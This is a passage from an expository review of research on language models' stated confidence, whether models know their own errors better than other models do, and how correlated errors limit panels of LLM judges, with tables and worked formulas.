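A confidence rating can also fail to predict correctness because it depends on the question and hardly at all on the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because someone has presented it.

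Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested how much the answer matters. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, then measured how the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings changed from one answer to another. For two such sets of probabilities P and Q with average M, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

where H is entropy. It is zero if the answer makes no difference to the rating. On trivia, general-knowledge and logic questions, most of the values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones. The researchers conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

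That conclusion is too strong. They count two sets of ratings as similar if the divergence is at most 0.1. Suppose a model gives the top grade with probability 0.9 to one answer and 0.6 to another, and the next grade down otherwise. The divergence is only 0.09 bits, but the difference could be useful for choosing between the two answers. The comparison also includes pairs that should get similar ratings, such as two wrong answers or two wordings of the right one. Scrambling the answer lowered the ratings Gemma 3 27B gave, so at least that model takes the answer into account.

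The evidence better supports the weaker claim that small models' ratings often depend too little on the answer. This agrees with the previous section's finding that, between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, stated confidence was higher for the right answer in only 56% of pairs.

Seo and colleagues then trained three models to make the distinction. For each trivia question, the model saw one right and one wrong answer. The training penalised the model if its rating probabilities for the two answers were too similar, if the right answer wasn't rated sufficiently higher on average, or if the two average ratings, as fractions, didn't add up to 1. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three models. It includes ConfTuner, the Brier-score training method from the previous section.

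| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Instruction to consider the answer | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| ADVICE | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| ConfTuner | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Simply telling the models to consider their answers had almost no effect. ADVICE helped a good deal, including on two sets of questions not used in its training. But ConfTuner did at least as well on average without comparing answers to the same question, so the improvement doesn't require explicit training on such comparisons.

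A model's stated confidence may also depend on who it thinks gave the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this directly by keeping the answer the same and changing only its apparent author, from the model to the user. Kumaran's prompts for both the rating and the decision introduce each answer as "Your previous answer". If models tend to trust or defend answers more when they take them to be their own, this tendency could be part of what the rating and the decision have in common.

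It is also unclear whether ADVICE adds any information beyond token probabilities. Seo and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the model's most likely answer was right, and took the wrong answers from its other samples. The model could therefore do well in training by giving low ratings to answers it would rarely produce, and token probabilities already measure how likely it is to produce an answer.

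## Does a model know more about its own errors than another model does?

Earlier sections showed that a model's confidence can predict its errors by tracking how hard the questions are. If that is all it does, another model could predict those errors just as well from the questions alone.

To test this, researchers have model A predict whether its own answers are right, have model B make the same prediction about A's answers, and compare the two. If A's self-report draws on information only A has, such as how firmly it has memorized a particular fact, A should do better. The test is fair only if B is about as able as A, because a stronger model could work out the right answer and check whether A gave it. B also needs the same examples of A's past successes and failures that A gets. And B has to be a different model, since a copy of A could reproduce its self-report.

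### Predicting what a model will say

The best-known early evidence for private knowledge is about whether a model can predict what it will say, true or not. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers trained one model on 30,000 such questions about itself, trained a different model on the same questions about the first one, and tested both on new datasets.

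Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, which levelled off at about 35% accuracy.

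The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions also changed, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. That would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the tone of a film review, since they can't compose a long output in a single step. It also limits what the result implies about errors, because a model can predict that it will name James Monroe as the third president without knowing that the correct answer is Jefferson.

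The advantage disappeared on a task closer to practical use. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports no advantage for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. After training on questions about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' earlier work than it seems to, because the questions resemble the "Are you sure?" task, on which they also found no advantage.

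Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models know what they will say, without training them for the task. He showed a model a question it had answered before, with the old answer removed, told it that the answer had been wrong (whether or not it had been), and asked for a different one. A model can do this reliably only if it can tell which answer it would have given. Since any new wording changes some answers, he compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which told the model that its answer had been lost in transmission.

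GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than they did in the neutral version on two sets of questions. Random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain the pattern. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. The experiment also didn't include another model for comparison. Models often choose the same option, so another model trying to avoid GPT-4o's answer could partly succeed by avoiding the one it would have chosen itself.

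Ackerman's other experiment came closer to testing whether a model knows about its own errors. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. He correlated this choice with whether the model had answered the question correctly before, controlling for visible features such as subject and length. The correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the choice just as well, even when misleading. Several models passed questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they were better than average at those.

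### Predicting whether the answer is right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They collected written answers to MMLU questions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and had another model mark them using the answer key. They then trained each model on about 10,000 marked examples to predict its own correctness, and separately to predict the other's. They read off each prediction in the same way as P(True). In one version the predictor saw the question and the response, and in the other it saw only the question and predicted whether the model being judged would answer it correctly.

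| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B (itself) | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B (itself) | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the models could see the responses, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, including Llama's own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

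The question-only version removes most of that advantage, because there is no answer to check. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the accuracy of these predictions, which was 77.6% for Llama predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen predicting Llama. This is weak evidence because a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would also score about 78%. The AUROCs are more informative: Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen by 0.03, and Llama was very slightly worse than Qwen at predicting Llama. On average, self-prediction led by about 0.01, which is no more than the typical sampling error of a single AUROC with some 3,500 test questions. The results therefore rule out a large advantage for self-prediction, but not a small one.

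Training might have obscured what the models knew about themselves, so the researchers also tested five smaller models without that training. Each judged its own answers and those of the other four. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. Three of the five, including Qwen3-8B, judged the others' answers better on average than their own. Gemma 3 4B's AUROC was 0.587 on its own answers and averaged 0.685 on the others'. One plausible reason is that the false beliefs that cause a model's mistakes also lead it to judge those mistakes correct.

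### What a predictor learns from the question, the option and the response

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each part of the text helps. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B was right on MMLU, showing it first only the question, then also the option Llama had chosen, and finally Llama's full response. They trained a second version on graded answers from eight models, including Llama.

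| What the predictor sees | AUROC, trained on Llama's answers | AUROC, trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question, option and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone provides about two thirds of the gain over chance in the first column. The chosen option adds 0.075, because the predictor can compare it with its own answer. The full response adds another 0.047. Xiao and colleagues attribute this last gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". But the responses averaged about 200 tokens and often contained calculations, so the predictor may also have detected faulty reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. In either case, the outside predictor got the information from text that any reader could see.

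Training on eight models' records improved the predictions at every step. It even helped Qwen3-8B predict its own correctness, raising the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.867. The comparison somewhat favours the broader training, which included eight times as many marked answers. When the researchers trained the Llama-only predictor until it stopped improving, its deficit shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

They also removed the name of the answering model from the prompt. The AUROC of the broadly trained predictor, which saw the question and the chosen option in this test, fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor had therefore mostly learned which questions models in general get wrong and which answers are false.

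### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

If models mainly report how hard a question looks, different models should give similar reports. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models on six benchmarks: general knowledge (SQuAD, without the passages that contain the answers), MMLU-Pro, legal questions, two sets of math problems (MATH and Omni-MATH), and scientific programming. In the main version of the test, before trying a problem, each model answered yes or no to whether it could solve it.

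Yes/no answers are hard to compare because some models are more cautious than others. Suppose one model says yes to 80% of the questions and another says yes to 20%, all of which the first also accepts. The models could be ranking the questions identically and differ only in their threshold for saying yes, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.25. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model says yes when a hidden continuous score reaches its threshold. It estimates the correlation between the two models' hidden scores, which is 1 in this example.

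For 20 models, this gives a 20-by-20 table of correlations. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scales that could explain the table. The strongest scale's share of the variation is the table's largest eigenvalue divided by 20. If the models had nothing in common, each scale would explain about 5%, apart from noise. On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55%. A single scale also stood out on MMLU-Pro, and two did on the legal questions. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

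On factual questions, then, the models largely rank questions similarly by difficulty, but differ in how hard a question must seem before they predict that they can't answer it. These predictions could still be useful, because the models' actual performance has a similar structure. A single scale explained about 68% of the variation in which models got which SQuAD questions right.

Apparent difficulty only partly matches actual difficulty. Across all SQuAD questions, their correlation was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 on questions that divided the models, meaning that between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes. Part of the drop comes from excluding the easiest and hardest questions, which leaves less variation to explain. But the questions that divide the models are also the ones on which a user most needs help.

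Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models how hard exam questions would be for students. The models' estimates agreed with each other more than with the students' results. Each model's estimates predicted its own mistakes barely better than chance.

### Is the more confident model the one that is right?

Models that share a scale may also have private knowledge of their own errors. To look for it, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the other's, and did the same with their results (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The subtraction cancels anything that makes a question look equally hard to both models. They then measured the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two differences. It is positive if the more confident model tends to be right,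 and zero if the difference in confidence is unrelated to which model is right.

The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Even values this small can arise without any knowledge of particular questions. For example, a stronger model will be more confident and more often right than a weak model that always answers no and is always wrong. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

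The signal on MATH came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant signal. When the researchers asked reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it first and then reported how that had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The report may still help someone decide whether to trust the answer, but producing it takes about as much computation as a second attempt at the problem.

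The models' reasoning about their own ability contained more information than their yes or no. Moran and Whiting picked one or two typical models per benchmark and asked each the same yes/no question 20 times. They compared the share of yeses with two simple regressions, one using only features of the question, such as its length, and the other also using features of the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, such as the number of hedging words. The table also shows the average of all the models' single judgments. Each is used to predict whether the named model answered correctly.

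| Benchmark and model | Model's own share of yeses | Average of all models | Question features | Question and reasoning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
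| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The regression with reasoning features beat the model's own judgment on three of the six benchmarks (law, MATH and MMLU-Pro), and for one of the two models on SQuAD, but it had the advantage of learning from answers already marked right or wrong. On the legal questions, even the regression using only features of the question did much better than the model. A fairer measure of what the reasoning text adds is the difference between the last two columns, which is positive in six of the seven rows, by 0.055 to 0.181. The text therefore adds information beyond those crude features of the question, and the model's yes-or-no judgment does not reflect some of it.

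When these regressions were trained on one kind of task, such as mathematics, they mostly performed close to chance on another, such as factual recall. A user would therefore need to train one on marked answers to the kind of question she asks.

In every row but one, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own 20 judgments did. The comparison favors the average, because averaging over many models removes noise that one model's repeated judgments share. Still, the result fits the account in which each model has a noisy reading of the same difficulty scale.

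### How agreement can hide private knowledge

Equal scores for self-prediction and outside prediction don't prove that the two contain the same information. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 200. Only A is right on another 100, and only B is right on the last 100. An outsider knows which questions B gets right and nothing about A, so it predicts that A will be right on the same ones. This prediction is correct for 600 of A's 700 right answers and incorrect for 100 of A's 300 wrong answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

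Now suppose that A's self-report has the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the outsider's prediction, with its mistakes spread evenly over all the questions. The self-report adds 0.14 bits per answer to the outsider's prediction, but comparing their AUROCs would miss this private knowledge because both are 0.76. On the 200 questions that only one model gets right, the self-report still has an AUROC of 0.76, while the outsider's is 0 because its predictions are always wrong.

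Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this idea to look for private knowledge in internal states. They gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it answered. They trained probes to predict whether one model's answers were correct, using either that model's activations or another model's. They used three datasets that tested factual recall and two that tested mathematics.

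On the full datasets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On factual questions, the probe of the model's own activations beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on mathematical ones it had no advantage.

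They put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

(own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

A later version of the test added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as an outsider. Gemma's own probe led by 0.034 on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which implies AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's probe and 0.50 for the outside probe. For the three smaller models, the lead on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 and was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. These figures are averages over layers. Comparing only the best layers gave leads of up to 0.081.

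The selection of questions also makes the advantage look larger, as the outsider's score of 0 in the example shows. If the outsider's activations reflect its own chances of success, they tend to predict the wrong outcome for the other model on precisely these questions. The result is still evidence of private knowledge, because a probe that had learned only shared difficulty shouldn't do better with one model's activations than with the other's. But a user can't pick out these questions without an answer key, because two models that give different answers may both be wrong.

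A model's private knowledge may be mostly about memory, which would explain the contrast between facts and mathematics. Two models trained on different data will store different obscure facts, and each model's activations may show whether it has retrieved the fact in question. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits this explanation. The difficulty of a calculation depends more on its structure, which any model can detect. The evidence is weaker for GSM1K, one of the two mathematics datasets, because each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 questions.

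Even for factual questions, much of the information that predicts a model's errors is available to other models, because any model can detect that a name is obscure. When the researchers gave a model only the names and nouns from a question, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance on the three factual datasets.

### From internal states to stated reports

The three studies are compatible, given what each measured. An advantage of a few hundredths of AUROC, on the fifth of questions where two models differ, would barely show in Xiao's full test sets. It would also be hard to detect in Moran and Whiting's single yes/no judgments, which came before the model had produced an answer.

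A model's stated reports may also leave out information that probes can find, as they did in Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B. Private knowledge in the activations helps someone reading the model's report only if the model puts it into words, and studies so far have found little sign that models do this without special training.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train it. They asked models trivia questions and asked separately whether they knew the answers. To score the replies, they used a measure from signal detection theory,

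d′ = z(share of yeses when right) − z(share of yeses when wrong)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Zero is chance, and the researchers treat 2.5 as nearly perfect. Gemini 3 Flash said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right, but also to 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and GPT 5.2 scored 0.94.

The training method makes many randomly altered copies of a model, tests whether each copy answers correctly and correctly judges whether it knows the answer, and shifts the model towards the more successful copies. It raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a measure of how well the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, from 0.29 to 1.02. This measure corrects for a habit of saying yes, but not for some questions being hard for models in general, so a model could also improve its score by learning only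 which questions look hard.

Park and colleagues addressed part of this problem by first teaching a model invented facts. They then trained it on ordinary trivia, with no questions about the invented facts, and it became better at judging which of those facts it knew. General familiarity with a name is little help here, because the names and facts are fictional. The experiment would be a stronger test of private knowledge if a second model, which had never learned the invented facts, were trained on the same trivia record and asked to predict which of those facts the first model remembers.

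## Do more judges, or more scores from one judge, add evidence?

Because one model can often detect another's errors, many researchers use language models as judges to mark answers or pick the better of two. A single judge makes mistakes, so some researchers use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. Others get several scores from one judge, such as separate scores for style and correctness, or a confidence in its verdict. How much evidence the extra judgments add depends largely on whether they are wrong about the same items as the original ones.

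### Measuring joint errors

Suppose two judges each mark 1,000 items and each is wrong on 300 of them. A two-by-two table shows how their errors overlap:

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A right | 574 | 126 |
| Judge A wrong | 126 | 174 |

If the errors were unrelated, both judges would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 items. In fact both are wrong on 174. The phi coefficient expresses this excess as a correlation. With a and b for the two error rates and j for the share of items that both judges get wrong,

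φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Here φ is (0.174 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.40. It would be 0 if the judges' errors were unrelated and 1 if they were wrong on exactly the same items. When the judges' error rates are equal, as they are here, φ is also the difference between B's error rate on the items A gets wrong (58%) and on those A gets right (18%).

Suppose there are two possible verdicts and neither judge favours one of them. A reader who already has A's verdict then learns from B's only whether B agrees. A is right on 77% of the items where B agrees and on 50% of the others, so B's verdict removes 0.044 bits of uncertainty about whether A is right. If the judges' errors were unrelated, it would remove 0.100 bits, about as much as the high/low report in the first section. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors therefore more than halves the information B's verdict adds.

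For larger panels, researchers often calculate an effective number of judges, using a formula from survey statistics. Count each judge's error on an item as 1 and a right verdict as 0, and let v be the variance of these values. The average over k judges with correlation φ has the variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ), while the average over n independent judges has the variance v/n. The two are equal if

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

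The two judges in the table count as 2 / 1.4 = 1.4 independent judges. However many judges a panel has, n stays below 1/φ, which is 2.5 here.

### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. A third of the pairs were ones people mostly agreed on, a third were the most disputed, and a third fell in between.

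The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The mean φ across all 36 combinations of two judges was 0.391, which gives

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By the same formula, five judges would already count as 1.95, and an endless panel as 2.56.

The judges tended to make the same errors. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, their individual accuracies would imply about 29 and 0.04, so unanimous errors were more than a thousand times as common as expected. Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. The mean φ was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones, and the highest φ for any two models, 0.60, was for Claude and Gemini.

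The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, which is better than the average judge (67.5%) and about the same as the best one (71.8%). On a second collection of sentence pairs, the best judge was clearly more accurate than the majority, at 84.2% against 77.7%. But finding the best judge requires marked answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who has none.

### Hard items make independent judges fail together

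A high φ doesn't prove that the judges share blind spots. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found more joint failures than independence predicts. But Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year earlier that such an excess can arise even if the programs fail independently on every input.

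The argument takes two lines. Let θ be the probability that a judge gets a certain item wrong. It is the same for all judges but varies between items, and the judges fail independently on each item. Two judges are then both wrong on that item with probability θ², and over all items

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance of θ is the amount by which the rate of joint errors exceeds the rate expected if errors were independent, so φ = (variance of θ) / (θ̄(1 − θ̄)), where θ̄ is the average of θ. φ is above zero unless every item is equally hard.

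Suppose two judges are each wrong 1% of the time on half the items and 59% of the time on the other half, which contains misleading questions. Their average error rate is 30%, the variance in error rate across items is 0.084, and φ is 0.40. They would produce the table above, with 174 joint errors, although their errors on any given item are independent.

This example also shows that the effective number, which describes the variance of an average, doesn't predict how accurate a panel's majority is or how much a reader can learn from the judges' level of agreement. If nine of these judges choose between two options, they count as 2.1 independent judges. Their majority verdict is right on almost all of the easy items but only 29% of the misleading ones, or 64% overall, which is worse than the 70% of a single judge. Yet the split of the votes is very informative, because the judges are unanimous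 on 46% of the items and right on 99% of those.

Kohli's panel shows the same thing more weakly. Its majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs with a unanimous vote and on 63.1% of the rest. If you know only the panel's overall accuracy, learning whether a vote was unanimous removes about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about whether the majority is right. Independent judges would have been right on almost all of their unanimous verdicts, so the panel's agreement is some evidence, but much less than it appears to be.

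### Controlling for difficulty

To separate difficulty from other causes of correlation, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This keeps the differences between the groups but removes every other link between the judges. The mean φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way accounts for about 15% of the correlation.

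The true share is probably higher, because items within a group still differ in difficulty. Three groups control for difficulty only imprecisely, like the heat ratings in the second section's ice cream example. Kohli also simulated the panel's accuracy if its judges voted independently within each group, and got about 94%, 22 points above the actual 72%. Difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten.

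For comparison, Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. These panels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, and Kohli suggests that the problem is therefore specific to language models. But the simulation can't show whether ten real people would make more varied mistakes than ten models, because labels drawn at random are independent on each item by construction. The formula implies a φ of 0.08 to 0.16 for these panels, all of which comes from differences in difficulty between items.

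One could also estimate difficulty from models outside the panel. A common tool is item response theory, which gives every model an ability and every item a difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(ability − difficulty)))

The number s describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Any correlation left between two judges after fitting this equation would have another cause. But this control can remove too much. If all language models misread a certain kind of sentence, the outside models will do badly on those sentences too, and the shared error will count as difficulty. A human measure of difficulty is therefore better for finding out whether models have weaknesses that people lack, while the models' own measure is better for finding out whether one more model adds anything to a panel of others.

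Most of Kohli's unanimous errors were on items that people also disagreed about. Of the 51 errors, 36 were in the third of items that people disputed most, and only 5 were in the third they disputed least. Those five are the best candidates for a blind spot the judges share. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen the official label, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong.

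Mistakes in the answer key have an even stronger effect. Suppose nine judges choose between two options and err independently on 10% of the items, but the key is wrong on 5%. On those items, every judge that answers correctly is counted as wrong. φ rises from 0 to 0.25, and the nine independent judges appear to be worth three. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found errors of this kind in MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam from earlier sections. On seven of its more than 12,000 questions, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

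### Choosing the same wrong answer

On a multiple-choice question, difficulty can explain why two models are both wrong, but not why they choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used public results from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

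On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option in 99.9% of cases, although nobody had announced a connection between them.

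The researchers then used a regression to find out which pairs of models are most alike. Pairs agreed more on errors when they had the same developer or architecture, but also when the models were more accurate. For two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts 60% agreement. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while having the same developer adds only 2 points.

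It isn't clear that better models are becoming copies of each other. The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, and they rarely are. As models improve, they stop missing ordinary questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors will be on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Capable models would agree on those even if they had nothing else in common. Either way, the agreement is misleading for anyone who relies on a panel.

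Shared errors also distort a judge's marks. A judge without the answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement among newer models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

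In Manrique and colleagues' study of Colombian law, the majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost 10 points better than their average of 74.6%. Voting would therefore help a user who had to pick a model without knowing which was best. The study's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true for a user who already knows that Gemini is the best model for Colombian law.

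They also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. The figure doesn't support this, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

The questions again caused some of the shared errors. Of the ten hardest, two asked about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to know. In another, an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Shared errors on these questions don't show how similar the models are.

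### What a weak judge can add

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that keeping only the few most accurate judges can discard useful evidence, even when most of the panel is redundant. A weak judge may rarely improve the verdict, but its disagreement can show which verdicts are uncertain.

Suppose a strong judge is right 85% of the time, a weak one is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two options and no other evidence, a reader does best by always following the strong judge, so the weak judge never changes the verdict and accuracy stays at 85%. But the strong judge is right on 89% of the items where the weak one agrees and on only 79% of those where it disagrees. Knowing whether the weak judge agrees removes only 0.015 bits of uncertainty per item, but it could help someone decide which verdicts to check by hand.

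Li gives the exact condition. Let Y be the right verdict, S the votes of the judges one keeps and D the votes of those one might drop. Keeping D reduces the uncertainty about Y by

H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, D) = I(Y; D | S)

This is the conditional information from the first section, with the remaining judges as the baseline. Dropping D is harmless only if that information is zero. Li states the result for judges that err independently, but the equation also holds for correlated judges. The equation doesn't include a judge's accuracy. On two-option questions, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a reader who knows its record can reverse its verdicts.

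The equation describes an ideal reader who knows how often each combination of votes has been right. With nine judges and two options there are 512 combinations, so a real reader has to estimate weights from a limited number of marked answers, and every extra judge adds a weight that may be wrong. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the nine judges. Weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. Also accounting for the correlations raised the score on three datasets by 0.4 to 1.4 points but lowered it on a fourth from 88.7% to 86.2%.

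Kohli's majority vote used nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made its verdict more accurate. This is consistent with Li's argument, because a plain majority vote gives each judge the same weight, so redundant votes can overrule a better one. A judge that makes the majority less accurate can still be informative if its vote is weighted properly.

Li's experiments are less convincing than the argument. They used four collections of paired answers, with 38 to 174 judges. On one, JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges chose the better answer 79.3% of the time and the full panel 73.9%. Li then converted the panel's scores into probabilities with a formula fitted to marked answers, and the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five on all four collections. But on JudgeBench the conversion also raised the full panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9%. The formula only rescales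 existing scores, so a jump that large suggests a fault in the experiment, perhaps that the right answers had leaked into the calculation. We therefore still don't know how much keeping weak judges helps.

### Five scores from one judge

Asking one judge for several scores is cheaper than asking several judges. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied such scores in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares a model's response with a reference model's. In one reply, the judge rated both responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

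Averaged over four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of the five criteria was above 0.93. Putting 0.93 into the formula for the effective number of judges gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.93) = 1.06, so the five scores count as about one. The comparison is loose because these are correlations between scores, not errors, and good responses may really be better on most criteria at once. Showing that a judge can't tell the criteria apart would require responses known to differ on only one of them, such as a correct answer in an ugly style.

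Feuer and colleagues also asked whether the judge's overall verdict follows from its five scores. They fitted one regression that predicts the verdict from the scores and another that adds the scores' squares and products, then kept whichever explained more of the variation in verdicts. The table shows the share it left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained by the five scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
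| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

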